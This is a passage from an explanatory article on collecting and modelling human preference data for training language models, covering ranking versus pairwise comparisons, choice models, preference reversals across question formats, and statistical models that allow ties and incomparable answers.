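Real replies carry less information than these limits. If 95% of raters will choose A+ over A, asking one more of them yields about 0.3 bits on average. Noise also counts toward the limits. A rater who chooses by tossing a coin yields a full bit, but it carries no information about their preferences. The high figure for ratings calls for particular caution because much of it concerns levels and distances, which are meaningful only if the rater uses the scale consistently.

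These figures also don't account for effort. Ranking four answers takes longer than choosing between two, and people may do it less carefully. For this reason, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) consider only small sets of answers in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and they cite advice to use no more than seven options.

### Why six pairs are not six answers

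A ranking of four answers can be split into six comparisons, but it carries fewer than six bits of information. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those are orders. Once the rater has put B above A and A above C, B must also be above C, so that comparison adds no information.

One mistake can also affect several pairs. If the rater misreads B, all three pairs that include B may be wrong. Three raters who each saw B in a different pair would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

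OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT faster by having raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the quirks of its examples instead of general features. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same answer eight times.

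The solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses. The model then scored each answer once instead of once per pair, which saved computation, and it predicted new comparisons much better. Lambert says this grouping has since become typical practice. Averaging also stops prompts with more answers from dominating the training. But it may overcorrect, because a ranking of nine answers, which can carry up to 18.5 bits of information, then counts no more than a ranking of four.

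Anyone judging a dataset needs to know how many rankings it contains as well as how many pairs. A thousand rankings of nine answers each make 36,000 pairs. If the pairs within each ranking were perfectly correlated, error bars that treated them as independent would be six times too narrow.

### The Luce and Plackett–Luce models

Another solution is to fit the ranking as a whole. This requires a model of how people choose from more than two options, and the usual one comes from R. Duncan Luce, whose idea of a smallest noticeable difference came up earlier. In Luce's model of 1959, the chance of picking an answer from a set S depends on its share of a total:

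P(A from S) = exp(rA) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers in S).

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(rC)) × exp(rB) / (exp(rB) + exp(rC)).

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, A has a 67% chance of being picked first and B then has a 73% chance of being picked second, so this ranking has about a 49% chance.

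Splitting a ranking into pairs replaces the probability of the whole ranking with the product of the probabilities of each pair. When four answers have equal scores, every ranking has a chance of 1 in 24, but multiplying the even chances for its six pairs gives 1 in 64. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods recover the right scores given enough data, and that fitting whole rankings is more precise in large samples. Their proof assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Recent methods such as the one in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) train language models on whole rankings, without a separate reward model.

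### Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicates

In Luce's formula, the odds of picking A rather than B are exp(rA − rB), whatever else is in the set, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This is reasonable when a new option takes votes from A and B in proportion, but it fails when the new option is nearly a copy of one of them. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people split evenly between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" to the list should leave "dog" with half the votes, but Luce's model with equal scores gives it a third.

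The same effect can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer style X to style Y, and a set holds three nearly identical X answers and one Y. The raters who prefer X have no reason to favour any of the three, so each X gets 20% of the picks and Y gets 40%. To match these figures, Luce's model must score Y above each X by ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. It then predicts that Y would beat X in 67% of direct comparisons, though only 40% of raters prefer Y. With three copies of X, this reversal happens whenever the majority is smaller than 75%.

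Training can magnify the error. With a β of 0.1, the ideal solution described earlier would multiply the odds of each Y answer against each X answer by about 1,000. If the developer had asked about pairs instead, it would have multiplied the odds of X against Y by nearly 60.

The failure in this example comes from pooling raters who want different things, though each rater is consistent. A single rater torn between accuracy and warmth could cause the same failure by favouring accuracy 60% of the time and warmth the rest. So incomparability can distort the scores in a best-of-several task even when the rater finds each pick easy.

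Xu and colleagues prove a more general version for two styles, X and Y, and raters who are indifferent between answers in the same style. The starting model writes sets of at least three answers. If X's share of the answers in sets containing both styles is larger than the share of raters who prefer X, then with enough data the trained model almost always writes Y. For example, if the starting model writes X 80% of the time and each set holds four answers, X makes up about 66% of the answers in mixed sets. This exceeds the 60% of raters who prefer X, so training removes the more popular style. A model that already mostly writes in the style most people prefer is therefore more exposed to this failure. Pairs avoid it because a pair with both styles is always half X.

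They also tested real reward models on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. In both formats it picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

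The reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. The one trained on sets of four did so in fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers in a set split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The raters were simulated and the sets deliberately lopsided, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens with people. But sets of this kind do occur outside experiments. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent and learn from the one the agent uses.

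Some training methods fail even when raters only compare pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the range of people's preferences, uses the probability that the language model gives a text as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be phrased in 100. The method makes each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, but the other has more phrasings, so the popular idea comes out only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since a longer message can usually be worded in more ways.

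### Remedies

Xu and colleagues do not settle on a remedy, but suggest converting each choice from a larger set into several pairwise comparisons. Whether this works depends on what the rater reported. If raters picked only the best of four options, one Y and three Xs, a vote for Y becomes three wins over X, while a vote for an X becomes one win over Y and two over the other Xs. Y then wins two-thirds of the comparisons between styles, and the error is exactly as large as before.

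Splitting works when the rankings are full. Raters who like X put all three Xs above Y, and the others put Y first, so X correctly wins 60% of the comparisons between styles. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same rankings gets the order right but overstates the majority as about 71%. Zhu and colleagues found this method more precise, but it is less accurate here because the raters do not follow the model. InstructGPT's approach of collecting full rankings and splitting them into pairs works better than its statistical inefficiency suggests.

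A different model of choice might also help. Tang and Feng's method can use any of a range of choice models to learn from best-of-several choices or partial rankings. On three open language models of seven to nine billion parameters, it beat competing methods on standard benchmarks. They tried two choice models. One was Luce's, which has the IIA problem. In the other, Mallows-RMJ, an answer's chance of being picked falls by a constant factor for every answer ranked above it. Mallows-RMJ violates IIA but does not solve the near-duplicate problem, because the best-fitting ranking still puts the most frequently picked answer, Y, first.

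A nested logit model, which Tang and Feng mention as an alternative but do not test, comes closer to what is needed. It lets similar options share random variation, so three near-copies can behave almost like one option with 60% of the picks. But someone has to decide which answers belong together, which is hard when they overlap only partly.

Near-duplicates can also distort scores computed from pairwise comparisons, once there are at least three kinds of answer. Suppose a third of raters rank descriptions of Paris in the order food, art, romance. Another third rank them art, romance, food, and the rest rank them romance, food, art. Food then beats art, art beats romance and romance beats food, each by two to one, so all three get the same score. If a near-copy of the romance description is added, art wins against one more rival and food loses to one more, so art moves to the top even though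 no rater's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose weighting each answer by how distinctive it is. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies share a weight. They tested this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model then judged the descriptions, playing raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the highest average score from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the weighted scores.

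The guarantee requires many comparisons of every pair and a good measure of how similar two answers are. Procaccia and colleagues say that their example does not show how common near-duplicates are in real data. A developer who collects best-of-several choices can check for the problem by showing similar raters some of the same answers in pairs. If X beats Y in pairs but each version of X loses to Y in the larger sets, the scores depend on which other answers were shown.

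## How people's answers change with the form of the question

A rater's judgment can depend on how the question is asked, as well as on the other responses on the screen. If people had one fixed ranking, they would reveal the same ranking whether they chose the better of two options, scored each one or named a price for it. Psychologists found around 1970 that the method affects the result. The size of this effect matters to anyone who wants to mix ratings and comparisons or substitute one for the other.

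### Choosing a bet and pricing it

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with the kind of bets that Slovic later used to argue that people construct their preferences. In the first, 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

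The students chose the safer bet about half the time. When they did, they put a higher price on the riskier one in 83% of cases. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. To test whether carelessness could explain this difference, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true order of preference and made random mistakes when choosing and when pricing. No error rates could reproduce the data. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others.

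The effect was smaller but still appeared under stricter conditions. When 14 students played for real money, after long instructions and two chances to reconsider, 56% of their safer choices ended in a reversal. When 66 other students named buying prices instead of selling prices, 51% did, and the opposite reversal rose to 27%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices. The researchers also interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing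 how someone could take points from them on every round by trading the bets with them in a circle, and two refused to change anything.

Scores from 1 to 7 need not conflict with comparisons the way prices do. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do. Prices depend more on the prizes, probably because both are in dollars. By the same logic, a rater asked how many minutes an answer would save might give its length more weight than a rater asked only which answer is better.

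### Judging things together or apart

Those students saw the bets in pairs when they chose and singly when they priced them, so both the question and the presentation changed. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the question the same and changed only whether people saw one option or both. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more, although that difference was weak on its own.

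A second experiment gave a clearer result. Students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

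| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A person who sees only one option relies on whatever is easy to judge, while a second option provides a comparison that makes the harder quality easier to judge. Hsee checked this by asking the students who saw only one programmer whether they had any idea how good the figures were. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

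Background knowledge makes a quality easy to judge, and Hsee and colleagues predict how judgments should change with the amount of it. Suppose two applicants, each judged by a different person, have test scores of 610 and 590. People who know nothing about the test will find both scores about equally good. People who know that the average is 600 will think 610 is good and 590 is bad, but if the average is 500, both will seem good. People who know the highest and lowest possible scores can make finer distinctions, and the gap between 610 and 590 will look bigger to them if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

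The form of the question may affect judgements of the earlier salt answers in the same way. Warmth is easy to notice in a single answer, while a wrong figure for the salt in a slice of bread is easy to miss unless another answer gives a different one. The same rater could therefore give B, the warm answer, the higher score when rating the two separately, but pick A, the accurate one, when comparing them side by side.

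Separate judgement is also a matter of degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare them. A rater on the fiftieth answer of the day can compare it with many earlier answers, though those may have been to different questions.

### Whether seeing more leads to better judgement

People can make clear mistakes when they judge options separately. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dinnerware, those shown 24 intact pieces valued them more than others valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference, reports a replication of Hsee's work with 403 participants. The preference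 for less under separate judgement reappeared in all three studies it lists, although in one it was less than half its original size. The evidence that people preferred more when they judged the options together was weaker.

Seeing both options does not guarantee a better answer. The Marginal Revolution blog post *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that a dictionary with 20,000 entries may be worse for most purposes than a smaller one, because it is heavier and slower to search. Comparison draws attention to the larger number whether or not it matters. A shop can exploit this by advertising how many colours a screen shows and not mentioning its battery life.

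Comparison can also exaggerate differences of degree. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, covers a 2004 finding by Hsee and Zhang about how happy people imagine an outcome would make them. People who saw two outcomes side by side, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, expected a bigger difference in happiness than there was between the reports of people who each saw only one. This did not happen when the outcomes differed in kind. A 2021 replication had mixed results overall but confirmed this pattern in its first study.

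The form of the question matters for chatbots because a user normally reads only one answer. Raters who compare two answers may notice that one covers eight points and the other six, a difference that no user would notice. But a false statement harms the user whether or not they notice it, so the format that exposes more errors is better, even though users will not read answers that way.

Most of this research concerns goods and money, but the form of the question also affects moral judgements. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024), published in the psychology journal *Cognition*, found that people's moral judgements can fully reverse from one response task to another, even when the same people do both tasks.

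### Ratings and comparisons of language-model answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same problem in the data that developers use. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one by one from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers combined three workers' judgements on each item and converted the ratings into an order. That order differed from the result of the comparison in about 59% of pairs, according to the paper's table. The introduction gives 58%, but it seems to have swapped the figures for people and for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same two tasks.

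The headline figure treats a tie in one format as a disagreement if the other format gave a preference. Separating those cases from outright reversals changes the picture:

| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and comparisons contradicted each other in about one pair in seven. That is a lot, given that most of the other pairs had a tie in at least one format and so couldn't produce a contradiction. When both formats showed a preference, the two disagreed about a third of the time.

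Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs and comparisons in 31%. Many of these ties come from the design of the two tasks. Two separate ratings tie whenever the numbers match, which is likely when about 80% of answers score above 4. The comparison screen, however, labelled its tie option "Use Sparingly".

The format's share of the remaining disagreement is harder to determine, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison task by checking a fourth worker's answer against the majority of the other three, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the two formats against each other by the same rule gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. Ratings and comparisons therefore matched about as well as one worker matched three others doing the same task. Since both sides combined judgements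 from three people, they ought to agree better than that, so the format probably has some effect. But the 58% mostly reflects how noisy such judgements are, and it does not measure the share of answers that change with the question.

GPT-3.5 did both the ratings and the comparisons with its randomness turned off, and the two still disagreed for 58% of pairs, so differences between people can't explain that disagreement. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed for 50% of pairs. The researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the two answers, which accounts for some of its many ties.

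In a further test, workers saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of pairs. The scale was the same, so this fits Hsee's view that seeing the options together changes the judgement. Confirming this would require knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree with each other, which the paper does not report.

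The workers' explanations are perhaps more informative than the percentages. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them all. Workers who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules. They gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second, which broke more rules, 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Workers can easily check a single answer against rules, but dullness is easier to notice beside a livelier answer. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which people rating answers favour dense ones and people comparing them favour accurate ones, so what each group favours probably depends on the task.

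Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which model looks best. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts. People judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, Alpaca with the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and Alpaca with the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated answers separately, the two reward models improved on Alpaca alone by almost the same amount, 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

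The paper concludes that each format favours the model trained on it. The human data support this only for comparisons. Under ratings, the difference was 0.7 points on 553 prompts, which is well within chance. The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one version of the experiment, responses picked by the ratings-trained model won more often than those picked by the comparisons-trained model under ratings (47.7% to 42.0%) and less often under comparisons (43.9% to 47.3%). A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of question may therefore overestimate the improvement.

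### Six interfaces in a live loop

In a 2022 paper, Ou and colleagues studied the form of the question in human-in-the-loop optimisation. Their text task used a small summarising model from that period.

They recruited 635 people online and kept 360, after removing those who answered too fast, took part twice or gave inconsistent personal details. Half of the 360 tuned summaries of three news articles, and half tuned the colours of three photographs. Within each task, 30 people used each of six interfaces:

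| Interface | What the person did | Ties possible |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Set a slider for one item | No |
| Pair | Chose the better of two | Yes |
| Several ratings | Set a slider for each item in a list | Yes |
| Strict ranking | Put a list in order | No |
| Ranking with ties | Put a list in order | Yes |
| Hybrid | Placed each item in a list on levels from "Terrible" to "Excellent" | Yes |

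Every interface had an "I don't know" option. For each article or photograph, the first four rounds showed almost random settings. After that, an optimiser proposed new settings until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

Single ratings were the slowest. People took longer per item than with pairs, and they went through more rounds than with pairs or several sliders. Part of the time difference may come from how Ou and colleagues filtered participants. They required at least three seconds per round for text and one second for photos, so the minimum time per item was higher when a round showed only one item.

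Work on robots suggests the opposite. Kharyal and colleagues cite an experiment by White and colleagues (2024) in which people found that rating clips of behaviour took less effort than comparing them. In Kharyal and colleagues' own user study, people who rated clips also reported a low workload. Comparing clips means watching two of them, while people can compare two photographs at a glance, so both findings could be right.

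The coefficients for pairs and the hybrid in Ou and colleagues' table can be converted back into approximate values for a typical participant. The times imply that each list held four items.

| Per article or photo | Summaries, pair | Summaries, hybrid | Photos, pair | Photos, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Seconds per item | 19 | 18 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Rounds | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
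| Pairs marked equal | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The paper's claim that lists take no longer per item than pairs holds for the summaries, but its own table shows that people were significantly faster per item with pairs when judging photos. The likely reason is that people have to know the article to judge a summary, and a list spreads the effort of reading it over more items, while photos require no such reading.

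Ou and colleagues also report that people express indifference most often in the hybrid. But a list of four contains six pairs, so each round offers six times as many chances for a tie as a single pair does. Per pair, people marked ties more often in the hybrid than in the pair interface for photos (about 17% against 6%), but less often for summaries (about 17% against 25%).

In the strict ranking, people could not report a tie. In the text task, they answered "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank items equally. For photos, they did so about twice as often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of these people were presumably indifferent and chose "I don't know" because it was the only way to avoid ranking the items. The number of "I don't know" answers therefore depends on what other answers the interface offers, and it cannot measure incomparability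 unless people can also report ties.

The paper recommends the hybrid largely because of its scores on "learned utility", the optimiser's own estimate of how much the person likes the current result. According to the text, the hybrid beat every other interface on this measure in both tasks. The table supports this for photos but not for summaries, where pairs scored well above the hybrid, by 0.229, and neither kind of ranking differed significantly from it. The other evidence is also mixed. People felt they had given clearer feedback with the hybrid than with pairs when they tuned photos, but not when they tuned summaries. In both tasks, they were about as satisfied with the hybrid's results as with those from pairs.

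Learned utility is also a doubtful way to compare the interfaces, because they used different optimisers. The sliders used a standard optimiser, the pairs used one designed for choices between two options, and the rankings and the hybrid used an extended version of the one for pairs. Estimates from different optimisers need not share a scale, and a high estimate may only reflect the optimiser's confidence. The summaries got shorter over the rounds, as the task required, but their overlap with a human-written summary did not measurably improve.

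The optimiser also discarded every tie and every "I don't know" answer from the pairs, rankings and hybrid, because it had no way to use them. The extra ties that people reported in the hybrid therefore did not improve the results. The experiment shows how people answer when they can say more, but not how well a system would perform if it used the extra information.

### When to rate, compare or rank

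Ratings suit questions about whether an answer is good enough, and work best for qualities a rater can judge without a second example, such as whether an answer follows explicit rules. For other qualities, raters need reference points, and Hsee's work suggests showing them examples of a poor, an average and an excellent answer before they start. Ou and colleagues' evidence suggests that a single slider is a weak choice for a feedback loop with one person.

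Comparisons suit things that are hard to judge alone, including many factual errors. They also take the least time per item when a glance is enough. Their main risk is that raters reward differences that users would never notice, such as a slightly longer list of tips. A developer can check for this by having other raters score some of the winners and losers one at a time. If the winners score no higher, the original raters may have responded to a difference that matters only side by side, or the scale may be too coarse to show a real difference.

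Ranking helps most when the items share material that takes time to read. At the speeds in the table, and ignoring ties, ranking four news summaries can give at most about 4 bits of information a minute, compared with 1.5 for choosing between two. For photos the limits are about 13 and 8.5, a proportionally smaller advantage that careless ranking could easily cancel. If raters rank, they should be able to mark ties, and labelled levels like those in the hybrid are worth trying, especially for visual work.

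Ratings and comparisons should not be combined in one dataset as if they measured the same thing. A small pilot can show how much they differ on a given task. The same raters judge the same answers in both formats, then repeat one format after a break. If their judgments differ between formats no more often than between the two rounds of the repeated format, the choice of format can be based on cost.

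## Recording "equal" and "cannot say" answers, and fitting them

Whatever form a question takes, some raters will have no preference to report. What they do then depends on the buttons they have:

| Answers on offer | Rater who finds A and B equal | Rater who cannot rank A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "A" or "B" | Clicks either | Clicks either |
| "A", "B" or "equal" | Clicks "equal" | Clicks "equal" or guesses |
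| "A", "B" or "cannot say" | Clicks "cannot say" or guesses | Clicks "cannot say" |
| All four | Clicks "equal" | Clicks "cannot say" |

Only the full set of buttons keeps indifference and incomparability apart.

### What developers do with undecided answers

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. People could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers split each "equal" answer between the two clips and dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Drago and colleagues report that this was still the most common approach in July 2026.

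Developers of language models often drop near-ties too. For its Llama 3 models, Meta kept pairs in which raters had marked one answer as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar answers (Meta's report, quoted in Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). Arena, by contrast, lets visitors declare a tie.

Splitting an "equal" answer means counting it as half a win for each side, so the loss is smallest when the two scores match. In a Bradley–Terry fit, 100 "equal" answers therefore have exactly the same effect as 100 forced clicks that divide 50–50, and the extra information from the "equal" button is lost.

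### What forcing does to the scores

Suppose one rater sees each pair of salt answers many times and always has to choose. The rater picks A+ over A 90% of the time, but splits 50–50 on A against B and on A+ against B. With equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit is some way off:

| Comparison | Rater's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
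| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The fit puts B midway, at 0, with A+ at some score s and A at −s. The best-fitting scores always give each answer the same total of wins as it has in the data. A+ won 90% of one set of comparisons and 50% of another, so its two predicted chances must add up to 1.4:

1 / (1 + exp(−2s)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) = 1.4.

The solution is s ≈ 0.58. The fit lowers A+'s win rate by 14 percentage points in the pair the rater could judge and raises it by the same amount in the pair the rater could not. Collecting more clicks doesn't help, because no set of scores can reproduce these results, as was also true when A+ beat A 73% of the time. If a developer trained a language model on these scores with β = 0.1, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of A+ against B, and of B against A, by about 300.

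With a "cannot say" button, the developer could drop both comparisons with B. The fit would then reproduce the 90% exactly, but the remaining answers would not determine B's score. The reward model would still give B a score, based on what it had learned about warmth and accuracy from other prompts. Dropping the comparisons avoids wrongly recording them as ties, but it also leaves no record that the rater could not make them.

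Forced answers may not split evenly. Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002), in *Coping with Ambivalence*, report six studies on removing a neutral option. Without it, consumers favoured whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and they became more averse to risk. Removing it also changed their judgements more for options with strong good and bad points than for options that were average throughout. A rater without a neutral button might therefore pick the accurate answer A most of the time, and the data would show a fairly firm preference. The rater may really lean towards accuracy, and a neutral button would let them avoid saying so, but we can't tell from the direction of the clicks alone.

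### Models with room for a tie

The Bradley–Terry model assigns zero probability to ties. Statisticians extended it to allow them long ago, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists this extension alongside others for home advantage in sport and for comparisons of more than two options. Two tie models are in common use.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge whose senses are not sharp enough will miss small differences. In their model, the judge compares the two options with some random error and declares a tie if the difference falls below a threshold, α:

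P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB − α))).

The chance of B over A has the same form with the scores swapped, and a tie takes what is left.

Roger Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement. He wanted the odds of A against B, among the answers that do express a preference, to stay exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, so that ties are most likely between equals. If d is A's lead over B, then

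P(A over B) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν),

P(tie) = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν).

The setting ν controls how common ties are. If equally good answers tie half the time, α is about 1.1, ν is 1, and the models predict:

| A's lead | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

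The difference matters when ties are discarded. If Davidson's model is right, the remaining answers still follow the Bradley–Terry model, so discarding ties wastes data but does not bias the scores. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a lead of 1 gives A about 4.4 wins for each of B's, compared with 2.7 under Bradley–Terry. A developer who drops the ties and fits Bradley–Terry would estimate the lead as about 1.5.

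Chen and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. In one test, they had a model write 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them automatically against a reference translation. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Translation quality fell when they added the tied pairs to ordinary training and marked the slightly better translation as the winner. The versions with a tie model trained on the same pairs without this loss. They did about as well as ordinary training on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

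The model trained on clear pairs alone also gave nearly every tied pair a preference probability close to 0 or 1, although the pairs were ties by construction. With β at 0.1 and the Rao–Kupper rule for calling ties, it recognised 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. The version trained with ties recognised 75% and 72%. The ties came from an automatic score rather than from raters, so the experiment is little evidence of what people mean by "equal". Still, the results suggest that discarding every close call is likely to make a model overconfident.

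Neither tie model can represent incomparability. Suppose the rater presses "equal" whenever they cannot rank A+ or A against B. Both models can reproduce this quite well by placing B midway between A and A+, close enough to tie with each. But they then predict, as Luce's threshold does, that a second correction will settle the choice. A rater torn between accuracy and warmth may still be unable to choose.

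### The four-outcome model

Drago and colleagues propose a model for all four buttons. It assumes that the rater judges each option on several criteria, such as accuracy and warmth, and it gives every possible reply a score. For two criteria, let d1 and d2 be A's leads over B on each, negative where A is behind. The scores are:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | (d1 + d2) / 2 |
| B is better | −(d1 + d2) / 2 |
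| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ × (size of d1 − d2) / √2 + β |

The chance of a reply is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β stand for the rater's general readiness to answer "equal" and "incomparable" respectively (this β is unrelated to the training penalty), and γ sets how strongly a conflict between the criteria pushes the rater towards "incomparable". If there is only one criterion and nobody answers "incomparable", the formula reduces to Davidson's.

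Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If A leads by 3 on accuracy and trails by 3 on warmth, the two preferences each score 0, "equal" scores 1 and "incomparable" scores 6/√2, or 4.24. The exponentials are 1, 1, 2.7 and 69.6, so the probability of "incomparable" is 69.6/74.3, or about 94%. If A leads by 3 on both criteria, the scores, in the same order, are 3, −3, 1 and 0, and the rater prefers A about 84% of the time. If the options match on both criteria, "equal" is the most likely reply, at 48%.

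However, these settings can make "incomparable" the most likely answer even when one option is better on every criterion. Suppose A leads by 5 on accuracy and by 0.1 on warmth. The model gives "incomparable" a 67% chance and a preference for A only 27%, because the formula measures the difference between the two leads and ignores whether they favor the same option. Drago and colleagues show that, with two criteria, γ must be below about 0.71 to guarantee that a preference is likelier than "incomparable" whenever one option leads on both. Lowering γ to 0.7 cuts the 94% to about 80%. With four or more criteria, no value of γ satisfies this condition together with the model's other requirements.

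Within those limits, the model can describe the rater who judged the salt answers. With γ set to 0.5, if A+ leads A by 15 on accuracy and matches it on warmth, the model predicts that A+ beats A 90% of the time. If A leads B by 40 on accuracy and trails by 40 on warmth, it predicts the reply "incomparable" almost every time, before and after the correction.

### Why the loss has hills in it

Fitting a model means finding the settings with the smallest loss. This is easiest when the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl, because every downhill path then leads to the bottom. When the score is a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley–Terry model and both tie models have convex losses. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible four-outcome model can have a loss that is convex in the differences between the options. A model is sensible in their sense if the most likely reply is a preference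 when one option is far ahead on everything, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on something.

When the rater calls a pair incomparable, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that reply. In the example with γ = 1, the loss is about 0.07 if the model scores A higher than B by 3 on accuracy and lower by 3 on warmth, and it is the same if these differences are reversed. Halfway between, where the model scores A and B equally on both, the loss is 1.74. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

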